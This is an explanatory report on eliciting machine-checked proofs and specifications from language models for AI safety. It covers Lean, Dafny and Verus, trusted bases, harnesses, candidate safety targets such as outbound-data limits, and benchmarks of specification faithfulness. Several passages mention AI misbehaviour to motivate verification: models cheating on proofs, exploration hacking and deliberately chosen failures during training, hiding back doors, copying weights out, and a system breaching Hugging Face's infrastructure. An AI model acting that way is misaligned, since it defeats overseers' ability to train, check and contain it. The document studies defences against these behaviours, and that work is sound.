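# Eliciting Formal Proofs and Specifications from Language Models for AI Safety Work

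## Machine-checked proofs, specifications and what elicitation means

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians use such proofs for arguments too long or intricate to check by hand, and programmers use them to show that software does what it should, as with the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Such software projects took experts a great deal of work, which is why formal verification remains rare in production systems, as Yao (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*.

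Language models are changing how much work formal verification takes. They can now write many formal proofs and draft specifications, the formal statements of what a program must do. Both are useful for AI safety work because AI agents write and run code that nobody reads in full. A proof covers every case included in its statement, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. What a model produces depends heavily on elicitation, meaning how people ask for it.

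### What a proof assistant does

Proofs in textbooks leave out a lot. Even very careful ones skip logical steps that a trained reader fills in, and Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning with language models, argue that the distance from such prose to a fully formal proof is larger than most people think. A proof assistant is software in which a person or a model writes statements and proofs in a formal language, with nothing skipped, and which then checks them. Most current AI work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a small Lean theorem, adapted from Stoskopf's *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (2026), a summer-school lecture:

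```
theorem product_bound (x y : ℝ) (hxy : x^2 + y^2 = 2) : x * y ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The first line states that for any real numbers x and y whose squares add up to 2, the product xy is at most 1. The second line is the proof script, which consists of one tactic, a command that carries out a chunk of reasoning. This tactic, `nlinarith`, automates arithmetic with inequalities, and the script gives it the hint that (x − y)² is never negative. Expanding the square gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy, so 2 ≥ 2xy and therefore xy ≤ 1. In longer proofs, the writer issues one tactic after another, and Lean displays the remaining goals after each one.

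Running the script produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel, the small core of the program, then makes the final check of this term. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects, and cannot make a false theorem pass. The developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, follow the same design and call it the de Bruijn criterion. It requires the part that everyone has to trust to be small, but allows the rest to be as complicated as necessary.

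A small kernel also makes a second opinion possible. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote an independent checker that can go through the whole of Mathlib, the community library of definitions and proved theorems for Lean, at a speed 20% to 50% below that of the original. (The kernel is still software: the release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference records the repair of a bug through which a malicious program could get any theorem accepted.)

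Mathlib supplies the real numbers in the example and the fact named `sq_nonneg`. Yao reports that it contained more than two million lines by 2025. Anyone who proves something new in Lean builds on it, and a good part of the skill, for a person or a model, is knowing what it contains and under which name.

Two features of Lean can make a proof look more finished than it is. One is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so users can state lemmas first and prove them later. The other is the axiom, a statement assumed without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which its users regard as harmless. Users can add more, but Lean cannot check that the additions are consistent. The chapter *Axioms* in the Lean Language Reference shows that assuming one false statement allows a one-line proof that 2 = 5. `sorry` itself relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`. The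 command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. If a theorem depends on a `sorry` in an imported file, the list includes `sorryAx`, even when the theorem looks complete in the editor.

### Program verifiers and automatic solvers

Software engineers more often use another kind of tool. A program verifier checks code against conditions that the programmer writes beside it, and it leaves most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in; Verus does the job for Rust, and Frama-C for C. The programmer states a precondition P, which callers of the function must respect, and a postcondition Q, which the function must deliver. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, describe what Dafny does next. From the code s it computes the weakest precondition wp(s, Q), the exact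 condition under which s finishes in a state where Q holds. What remains to show is the implication

P ⇒ wp(s, Q).

Dafny passes this to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, using built-in rules for arithmetic, arrays and the like. The solver looks for a counterexample. If it establishes that none can exist, the code counts as verified.

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in Verus. A function loops over a list of integers and returns an upper bound, and its postcondition requires every element to be less than or equal to the result. Because the code contains a loop, Verus cannot prove this until the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every iteration. Here the invariant is that the current bound is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus then generates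 three queries for the solver, which check that the invariant holds before the first iteration, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. For the second query, the solver assumes that the invariant holds for the first i elements but fails once the next element is included. Some element must then exceed the new bound. It cannot be an earlier element, because the old bound was at least as large as all of those and the new bound is no smaller. It cannot be the next element either, because the loop raises the bound if needed to cover it. The assumption therefore leads to a contradiction, which proves that each iteration preserves the invariant.

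The programmer wrote two conditions there and no proof steps, and the saving can be large. Bakšys and colleagues set a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad side by side in the two systems: show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor. In Dafny the proof is empty, since the solver does everything. A Lean proof by a specialised AI system runs to more than a dozen lines of tactics. (The comparison flatters Dafny a little, because the Dafny version assumes the basic properties of the greatest common divisor, where Mathlib constructs the notion from first principles.)

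A user of a verifier like Dafny gives up having only a small amount of code to trust. The verifier produces no proof object that a second program could recheck, so the user has to trust the solver. Z3, the usual solver, has 519,367 lines of code by Shah and colleagues' count, and researchers have found bugs in it. Sundance, Shah and colleagues' own solver, has about 13,600 lines and produces a checkable proof whenever it rules out a counterexample, though it handles somewhat fewer problems than Z3. If solvers like Sundance become widely used, this disadvantage will shrink.

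Language models currently do better in systems where the solver handles more of the proof. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and had models write the code and any proof each system needs. Gemini-3 Flash, with fifteen rounds of correction, succeeded on 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds, succeeded on 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. Dafny's lead looks solid, but the order of Verus and Lean depends on the model.

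### A specification for a file checker

A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do. Examples include preconditions, postconditions, and a single sentence about a whole system. In pure mathematics, the counterpart is the statement of a theorem.

Take a file checker: a small piece of code that receives the path of a file, such as `/work/notes.txt`, and decides whether a program may read it. The owner of the machine has a requirement, in English: "only files inside /work". Let `allows(p)` stand for the file checker's answer on the path p. A first formal version of the requirement is

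for every path p: if `allows(p)` is true, then p starts with "/work".

In Lean, this takes one line and looks much like the theorem about x and y, with a path in place of the numbers and the file checker's approval as the hypothesis. To prove it, a person or model would go through the code of `allows` and show that every way of reaching the answer "yes" requires the path to begin with those five characters.

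Such a proof would cover each of the infinitely many strings of characters that anyone could submit as a path, including strange ones that no tester would think of. It would hold however well or badly the file checker's code is written. If a programmer later changed the code so that the property failed, Lean would reject the old proof with an error.

It would also depend on things outside itself. The proof is about `allows` as somebody defined it in Lean, and the code that runs on the machine may be a translation of that definition, or the definition may be a translation of the code. The trusted base is the usual name for everything that has to be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean: the statement, the definitions, the axioms, the kernel, and any translation from real code. It also includes the assumption that the formula above correctly expresses "only files inside /work",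 which the proof does not establish.

### Why proofs and specifications differ

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Most consequences of using language models to write formal proofs and specifications depend on that distinction.

A machine can decide whether a proof is valid. The kernel runs the same check whether the proof came from an expert, a model that failed nine hundred times before, or a model that cannot explain why the argument works. An unreliable author is therefore acceptable, and the check usually takes little compute. Because models sometimes cheat, the developers advise treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and checking them with a stricter procedure, which is also automatic.

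No comparable check exists for whether a formal statement captures the intended meaning, because that meaning is in somebody's head or, at best, in an English sentence. Ma (2026) tells students in the course notes *Building Proof Agents* that a valid proof of the wrong statement is a failure, even if every line compiles.

Some wrong statements are noticed because they can't be proved. Ma's running example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n². In Lean the writer must choose a range for the sum, and a range that is one too long makes the theorem false, so every attempt to prove it fails and somebody eventually checks the statement. The dangerous mistakes leave the statement true. For example, the postcondition of the earlier function, which returns an upper bound for a list, is also satisfied by a function that ignores the list and always returns the largest integer the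 machine can represent. A verifier will accept that function too. This is fine if the programmer wanted just any upper bound, but if she wanted the largest element, the specification is far too weak, and she can't tell that from the verifier's output.

Mistakes in specifications are common enough to matter, even when experts prepare them carefully. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the company Harmonic that found errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a Lean benchmark, even though its makers had tested them. Machines can help find such errors. For some of their harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues proved in Lean that each clause of the specification was satisfiable and that removing any clause would allow unwanted programs, but someone still had to decide which programs were unwanted. They conclude that as models take over the proving, people should focus less on how the code works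 and more on whether the specification is correct and complete.

### Elicitation, harnesses and budgets

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task without building a new model. Methods include rewording the prompt, giving the model tools, searching over many attempts, allowing more compute, and light fine-tuning (a little extra training on examples of the task). The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance when simply asked and its performance with good elicitation.

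In the AlgoVeri tests, Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny between its first attempt and its fifteenth round of correction, using only the verifier's error messages. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving after about three rounds of the same process, so a method that works for one model may do little for another. A report that a model cannot prove something therefore needs to describe what its testers tried.

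Most elicitation today happens through a harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, feeds back results, keeps notes and determines when to stop. Stoskopf reduces it to a loop in which the harness gives the model the current goal and a record of earlier attempts, the model proposes an action, such as a tactic or a library search, and the harness runs it and stores the result. The loop repeats until the kernel accepts a proof or the budget runs out. The model keeps nothing between calls, so its only input is what the harness sends.

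In an example from the same lecture, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, chance of getting fifty steps right in a row. With the loop, a checker catches each wrong step as it happens and the model can retry it, which makes the fifty-step proof feasible.

The budget is the limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money, time or attempts for one task. Researchers often count attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In many fields this figure is slightly misleading, because a user with a hundred answers, one of them right, still has to find the right one. With formal proofs, the kernel can pick it out by checking each attempt, so pass@100 is close to what a user with the money for a hundred attempts would get. With specifications, a hundred candidate formalizations of "only files inside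 /work" may well include a perfect one, but a person still has to recognise it.

### From GPT-f to general-purpose models

Language models entered the field in 2020 with GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI for the Metamath proof system. As Stoskopf recounts, the model suggested candidates for the next step of a proof, the proof system rejected invalid ones, and a search program explored the rest in order of the model's confidence. LeanDojo, an open toolkit released in 2023, extracted training data from Mathlib and let programs interact with Lean. Its prover looked up relevant lemmas before choosing a step, and solved about a quarter of the problems in miniF2F, a collection drawn largely from mathematical competitions. For the specialised provers that followed, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, models translated hundreds of thousands of informal problems into Lean and attempted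 proofs, and the proofs the kernel accepted were used to train the next version. Goedel-Prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F in 2025 with 32 attempts per problem. By then, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together scored at silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand and with up to three days of computing for a single problem.

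Another line of work used general-purpose models without the special training. Yao traces it to COPRA, a 2023 system that gave GPT-4 feedback from the proof assistant and a way to look up lemmas. COPRA scored 30.7% on miniF2F, slightly above LeanDojo's trained prover. The approach improved as general-purpose models did, and by 2026 a harness might be an off-the-shelf coding agent with Lean tools. Claude Opus 4.6, with tools for Rocq, proved ten of the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, using about 1.9 billion tokens. In Yao's own experiments GPT-5.4, with a search tool for Mathlib and up to 50 calls per task, wrote verified Lean code for 95.0% of 423 program specifications. Specialised provers still exist, but Stoskopf summarises 2026 as frontier models in harnesses, and he considers miniF2F and its harder successor PutnamBench nearly saturated. Progress has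 been slower in real projects. On SorryDB, a collection of unfinished proofs from 78 live Lean repositories, the best single set-up in a paper from early 2026 filled 30.3% of the gaps.

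## Choosing a safety question that a formal result can help answer

A proof establishes only what its statement covers, and most worries about AI have no agreed formal statement, so a poor choice of what to prove can waste all the effort that follows. There are three kinds of candidates: theorems in the mathematics of alignment, properties of the software and hardware around AI systems, and properties of a trained network itself. For each, it helps to ask what the formal statement would be, what the proof would establish, and what people would still have to take on trust.

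### Theorems in alignment theory

Some proposals for training trustworthy AI rest on mathematical arguments. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) centres its 2025 research agenda on asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system that meets some specification if the process has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team sees this as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be weak evidence about future ones, and full formal verification, which may be too hard.

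Its main example is debate, which trains an AI system through a game designed so that the winning strategy is to give honest, accurate answers. A formal statement would fix the rules of the game, each player's computing power and the reliability of the human judge. The proof would show that a player does best under those rules by answering correctly. A developer would still have to argue that training taught the system to play the game well, that the system will behave similarly once deployed, and that being right most of the time is good enough.

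Those arguments are hard to make. A model might avoid certain behaviour during training so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. The system would then never reach the strategy that the theorem describes. Being right most of the time also provides limited reassurance. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. If ε is one in ten thousand, a system that answers a million questions gets about a hundred wrong. The theory treats these errors as random, but UK AISI worries that a capable model could choose where to fail.

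The theorem is also unfinished. In some debate games, a dishonest player can quickly construct an argument that an honest player would need exponentially long to refute. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. When the team published the agenda, it was still working on a version of debate that avoids this problem.

Some open problems on the team's list suit a language model with a proof assistant because they are already mathematical. One is to settle the Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture. Another is to weaken the assumption, in a draft proof about debate, that one player can estimate probabilities accurately. Other problems require a definition, and Lean can't check whether a definition is the right one. For example, debate rewards correctness, but the team would like a formal definition of honesty, which is a weaker requirement because an honest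 system can be mistaken.

### Software and hardware around AI systems

A formal result can also concern the ordinary code and circuits that AI security depends on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the whole field, suggests several such projects, including a proven limit on how much data a machine, process or AI agent can send to outside networks. For example, the proof might show that at most one gigabyte leaves the network in any 24 hours, whatever the agent does. If the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) take up a terabyte, stealing them through that network would take about a thousand days.

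The proof would cover every program that the agent could run. It would assume that the hardware works as its manual describes, that the compiler translates the code correctly, and that the formal model of the network includes every way out. Such a model usually omits side channels, which leak information through timing or power use, for example.

Gekker and colleagues also suggest proving that an AI's rewrite of a program behaves exactly as the original did. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the rewrite must also reproduce any mistakes in the original's behaviour.

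Designers can make proofs easier by making systems simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres for running AI models with strict partitions, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols between the partitions. Gekker and colleagues argue that verifying a commodity processor with billions of transistors is probably impractical, but that it might be feasible to verify a proposed device that only stores a model's weights and runs the model, because it would have a small set of operations. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to produce verified software for serving language models, where a flaw could break the isolation between customers whose queries share a GPU.

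This kind of target has become more urgent. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that in the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking abilities and got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A verified boundary helps against such an attack only if the loophole would have been in the verified part. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* adds that attack is structurally easier than defence and that many industries can't patch their software quickly. Makers of medical devices, for example, face regulation of software updates. For such industries, ruling out a whole class of bugs in advance is more useful than fixing bugs one at a time.

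### Properties of a trained network

The most desirable theorem would be about the model itself, for instance that no input makes it produce harmful instructions. Nobody knows how to state that theorem, because "harmful instructions" has no formal definition. Narrower statements are possible, such as that every input in a given range produces an output in another given range. For small networks, a verifier can sometimes prove this by passing intervals of values, instead of single numbers, through the network layer by layer. The intervals tend to widen at each layer, and in a large network they can become too wide to rule out any output.

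In *Compact Proofs* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about networks by using knowledge of how the network works inside. They studied toy transformers (small versions of the architecture behind language models) trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on every possible input, which takes far too long for anything realistic. Somebody who understands the network's mechanism can skip most of the inputs, but may have to accept a looser bound on the accuracy. Even then, the cost of a proof grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the model's width. At a cubic rate, a model a hundred times as wide needs a million times as much work. (The proofs were also numerical arguments in ordinary machine-learning code, with no proof assistant to check them.)

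Some advocates of formal methods for AI security have concluded from this result that proofs about the learned component aren't feasible. That seems right for today's large models, which are deeper and wider than the model studied here and have much less well-defined tasks. A single toy problem can't rule out a better method, but researchers choosing a target now shouldn't count on one being found.

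Small networks inside larger machines look more promising. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), discusses neural certificates for systems such as a network that controls a power grid. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the property of interest. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that keeps falling as the system runs, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. If such a function exists, the system settles down. Finding one may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so an untrusted AI can do the search. We must still assume that the equations describe the real grid.

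### Proofs as oversight of untrusted output

People usually judge an AI's work by inspecting it, which gets harder as the amount of work grows. Scalable formal oversight means requiring a proof from the AI. *Proofs, Not Prayers*, by von Hippel, describes a version in which a user asks for a calculator app, and the AI must also prove that the app has stated properties, such as having no vulnerabilities. A proof assistant then checks the proof. The term also covers monitors that enforce rules on an AI's actions while the AI runs.

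This arrangement doesn't depend on the AI's motives. A model that tries to hide a back door in the app still has to prove that the app meets the specification. If the specification rules out the back door and the rest of the trusted base is sound, the model will not find a proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects on this point, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Mathematics already works this way. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and according to Tech Policy Press, anyone can download the machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes without access to the model.

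Scalable formal oversight needs models that can write code and proofs together, at a price people will pay. If elicitation falls short, the user loses a useful program but doesn't receive an unsafe one. The danger is indirect, because people who find the check too slow or expensive may stop using it. Von Hippel concedes that cost is a problem, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the customer as well as the developer has to want the check. He also concedes that the method won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, since it only covers claims that people can prove or disprove.

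The Safeguarded AI programme began with a similar but more ambitious plan. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In the second version, from May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely and shifts the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Because AI has progressed faster than the programme expected, it has also moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for them.

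Much of that tooling is a very large harness. Ammann wants a shared store of programs, specifications and proofs in which many AI agents can work in parallel. It would accept a theorem only if its proof checks, and would keep a record of failed approaches. She argues that today's proof software was built for humans and won't work at the scale she has in mind.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Ammann thinks people will need to focus on specifications, so part of the programme develops ways to write and audit them, for example by identifying edge cases and hidden assumptions. (She uses "elicitation" differently, to mean helping people articulate what they want from a system, including things they know but have never put into words.) A specification might cap the probability of some harm relative to doing nothing, and Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in choosing the cap.

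### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a Python testing library used by about a million developers, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he first argues that even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treats a computer's rounded floating-point numbers as exact real numbers is irrelevant to the actual model, because rounding causes real bugs. Supporters of gatekeepers can accept nearly all of this because they leave the network unverified and check only its outputs. His objection therefore applies to proofs about large networks but has little force against scalable formal oversight.

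Safety questions about the world outside the computer are harder to answer with a proof. The paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed combining a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches reality. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to formally verify that the DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

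On a more modest reading of that proposal, a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the theorem would state that the machine makes only sequences on the list. That claim is about software and hardware, and someone could plausibly prove it. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, since no proof can certify the list and researchers will keep needing sequences that are not on it yet. But it can do this with ordinary expertise, one sequence at a time.

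The same difficulty arises in pure software. A programmer can prove that no incoming message, however malicious, makes her program overrun its memory, but not that her program's own messages will never set off an unknown bug in a stranger's server. To state that second claim formally, she would have to describe every server in the world and define what counts as harming it. Supporters of formal methods answer that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose important properties are provable. They also point to fields such as chip design, which already have formal models and design rules that work well. In practice, though, engineers rely on experiments to choose their models and build in large margins for whatever the models leave out, so a proof based on such a model can still miss problems that the model omits or gets wrong.

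Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools could replace generally capable AI. He favours building them, but expects hand-written software to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also points out that a tool easily becomes an agent if somebody repeatedly asks it what action to take next and carries out the answer. A possible reply is to keep machine learning but have the system accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. That answers the competitiveness objection for problems that people can state formally. It does little to prevent tools from being turned into agents, because nothing forces other people to keep those restrictions.

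Much of this disagreement depends on how AI would do harm. If the harm would come mainly through hacked software and stolen weights, proofs could prevent a good part of it. They would do much less to prevent harm from persuasion or biological weapons. Some advocates now describe verified components as one layer of defence among several, partly because side channels remain. Most of the objections do not refute this more modest claim.

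### How specialists rank it

There is little evidence about what specialists think. Gekker and colleagues conducted five interviews and then held a workshop, where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated projects in AI security by importance. The project later titled "formal verification of security properties" came tenth of 68, or ninth after the researchers merged two overlapping projects above it. The experts rated an earlier, narrower wording, which covered provable assurances against specific actions by unaligned AI, such as a model copying itself out of the company that runs it.

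The exact rank means little. The researchers converted the experts' scores from a 1-to-5 scale into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a project's rank depends mostly on how many experts gave it a five. This project averaged 35.20, and that average and the published spread appear to come from ten scores: three fives, five fours and two threes. Changing one five to a four would have dropped the project to fourteenth or lower, and changing one four to a five would have lifted it to fourth.

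Its score for cost-effectiveness was only 0.03, against 2.29 for the top project, a public hub of security resources. The researchers divided each project's importance by the effort required, which seven further experts estimated, and then by the number of existing efforts plus one. Other big engineering projects did equally badly. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer works on it, came fourth for importance but scored 0.02. Gekker and colleagues think AI coding agents may make verification take much less effort, and if they are right, 0.03 is too low. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company whose products fit closely with the recommendation on formal verification.

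### A test for a good target

A good target has a statement that is much shorter than its proof. People have to read the statement, but the kernel checks the proof, so most of the labour saved comes from this difference in length. The limit on outgoing data can be stated in one line, though its proof may have to cover an entire network stack. A full specification of a calculator app, with every button and error message, could be as long as the app's code and no easier to read. The length of a statement includes any new definitions it relies on.

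The terms of the statement should also have definitions already, preferably ones that other people use, as bytes, file paths and prime numbers do. Honesty doesn't have such a definition yet, so a project that needs one has to do philosophical work before it can prove anything.

Finally, if the result is false in practice even though the proof checks, someone should be likely to notice. Anyone can test a limit on outgoing data by trying to send more than it allows. Mathematicians who build on a theorem will run into problems if its definitions are wrong. A proven bound on the chance of a catastrophe over the next century does badly on this criterion, because people might not find the mistake until the catastrophe happened.

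When a question fails this test, a narrower version may pass. For example, "this DNA is safe" fails, but it can be replaced with "this machine makes only sequences on the list," which does reasonably well. "The model can't escape" also fails, and the limit of one gigabyte a day can replace part of it.

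## Getting a model to write the specification

The limit of one gigabyte a day sounds precise, but it has at least two formal readings. Let sent(a, b) be the number of bytes that leave the network between times a and b. One reading limits each calendar day:

for every date d: sent(start of d, end of d) ≤ 10⁹.

The other limits every stretch of 24 hours, whenever it begins:

for every time t: sent(t, t + 24 h) ≤ 10⁹.

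Under the calendar version, an agent could send one gigabyte just before midnight and another just after. That may be tolerable for someone guarding a terabyte of model weights, but it is enough to leak an entire 1.5-gigabyte file. A model told to "write the specification" has to pick a version, and its output may not indicate that there was a choice.

### Listing the ambiguities and asking about them

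The person who wants the guarantee therefore starts by writing down the requirement in English, along with whatever she hasn't decided yet, such as whether data that the network resends after an error counts twice. She can then have the model ask questions before it writes the specification. A model can easily produce fifty questions, most of them pointless, so it helps to allow only questions that come with two formulas and a case where they give different results, like the midnight case above. Answering these takes a few minutes, whereas finding the ambiguity later may mean redoing a proof.

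The benefit is hard to quantify because the main studies of model-written specifications give the model a fixed text and no chance to ask questions. One of them, *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much guessing can hurt a model's results. It sets 400 programming tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a short requirement, writes a specification, and then writes code that a verifier must accept against that specification. A hidden reference specification settles any detail the requirement leaves open, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable guess.

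In one of the C tasks, a function adds the number stored at address b to the number stored at address a. Claude Sonnet 5 included the sensible condition that the number at b stays the same, but the verifier failed to prove it. The specification allowed a and b to be the same address, in which case changing one number changes the other and the condition is false. Qian and colleagues instead present this as a richer specification that was harder to prove. Asking the user would have settled whether the two addresses can be the same.

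### Showing the model the requirement, the code or both

Often the code already exists, and someone has to decide whether to show it to the model. Early work mostly showed the model only the code. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) introduced FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs whose correctness they had checked by hand, and asked models to infer specifications from the code. With a plain prompt, the better models produced specifications that the verifier accepted about 10% of the time. When Le-Cong and colleagues renamed variables or rewrote statements in equivalent ways, three leading models failed on 27% to 39% of the variants of programs they had previously handled successfully.

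Those programs were correct, so Le-Cong and colleagues could count the verifier's acceptance in a specification's favor. People usually verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. For this situation, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, built a benchmark of 1,403 C programs written by human contestants for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 500 are correct and 903 give wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the specifications, and Frama-C checked the programs against them.

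Wang and colleagues first compared three kinds of input on the correct programs. One consisted of only the requirement and the function's signature, meaning its name, inputs and output type. The table gives the share of specifications that Frama-C verified across all three models.

| What the model saw | No branches or loops | Branches, no loops | Single loops | Nested loops | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
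| Code only | 61.1% | 61.6% | 17.6% | 5.2% | 22.7% |
| Requirement and code | 60.4% | 54.2% | 13.3% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Requirement and signature | 54.2% | 31.6% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.3% |

Hiding the code from the model does little harm with the simplest programs but severe harm once there are loops. Much of that harm is unavoidable, because Frama-C needs loop invariants and nobody can write an invariant for a loop they haven't seen.

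The lead of the code-only prompt is more suspicious. One contest problem describes a growing figure: the first rhombus is a single cell, and each later one adds all the cells that touch its sides. The task is to count the cells in the nth rhombus, and the correct program simply returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only this program, it wrote the postcondition "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1", which Frama-C proved immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the count as the problem does, starting from 1 and adding 4(n − 1) cells at step n, and it stated as a lemma that this equals the formula. The lemma is true. If the formula holds for n − 1, the next count is

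2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1.

But that is a proof by induction, which Frama-C's automatic solvers didn't find, so the specification counted as a failure. It was still the better specification, because the code-only version just repeats the program's single line and doesn't describe rhombuses. If the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, a model that saw only the code would probably have copied the mistake into the specification, and Frama-C would have accepted it.

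### How bugs get into the specification

Adding the requirement doesn't fully protect against this. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the programmer starts the search from 0. For a list of negative numbers, the function returns 0, which isn't in the list. A faithful postcondition requires the result to be an element of the list, so verification correctly fails. A model that follows the code closely may instead write a postcondition that requires the result to be at least as large as every element and either 0 or in the list. This matches what the code does, so the verifier accepts the function despite the bug.

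Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving the models the 903 incorrect programs along with the requirements, without mentioning that anything was wrong. The models wrote 1,730 specifications in valid syntax, and Frama-C accepted the buggy program under 185 of them, or 10.7%. They then ran the specifications on test cases to see why, and classified 111 of the 185 as describing the buggy behavior and the other 74 as too weak to rule it out. Frama-C accepted the buggy program under only 33 specifications from GPT-5.5, the strongest model, but 27 of these described the buggy behavior.

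Rejections were much more common. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C rejected 694 of the buggy programs, but the tests could confirm only 235 of those specifications as faithful. The others were wrong in some different way or too complicated to classify. The classification agrees only moderately with human judgement, and it left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications undecided, so the true number of faithful specifications may well be higher. Under the same kind of prompt, Frama-C accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs. Acceptance is therefore some evidence that a program is right, but rejection is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because most correct programs are also rejected.

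Asking a model in plain language is currently the better way to get a good guess about whether a program is correct, though the answer is not a proof. Wang and colleagues tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model traces the program's states in English and then judges whether the program is correct. On a subset of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt recognised 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 6.4% of the buggy ones.

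Better elicitation would probably improve the formal results, since Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode. It's less clear that a stronger model alone would solve the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote valid syntax for 80.5% of the buggy programs and GPT-5.4-mini for 54.3%, but the share that received a confirmed faithful specification was almost the same, at 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

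### Asking for each kind of condition separately

Preconditions and postconditions express what the user wants, so the model should write them from the requirement and the signature. Loop invariants depend on the code, so the model has to see the code to write them. It can safely revise the invariants any number of times because the verifier rejects wrong ones, provided it can't change the postcondition.

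Qian and colleagues built this separation into a method called CODENOVA. The model first breaks the requirement into small constraints, grouped by role: which inputs are allowed, what the function returns and what it changes. It translates these into the specification language, compares the result with the requirement and fills in what is missing. The specification is then frozen, and the model writes the code. If verification fails, the model may repair only the code and the invariants.

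Breaking the requirement into a list of constraints helps the model include routine conditions. For example, the specification of a function that overwrites one array element needs a condition on the new value and another stating that the other elements are unchanged. In one Python task, the function returns x if a flag is true and y if it is false. The ordinary prompt produced only the condition for x, and the constraint list added the condition for y.

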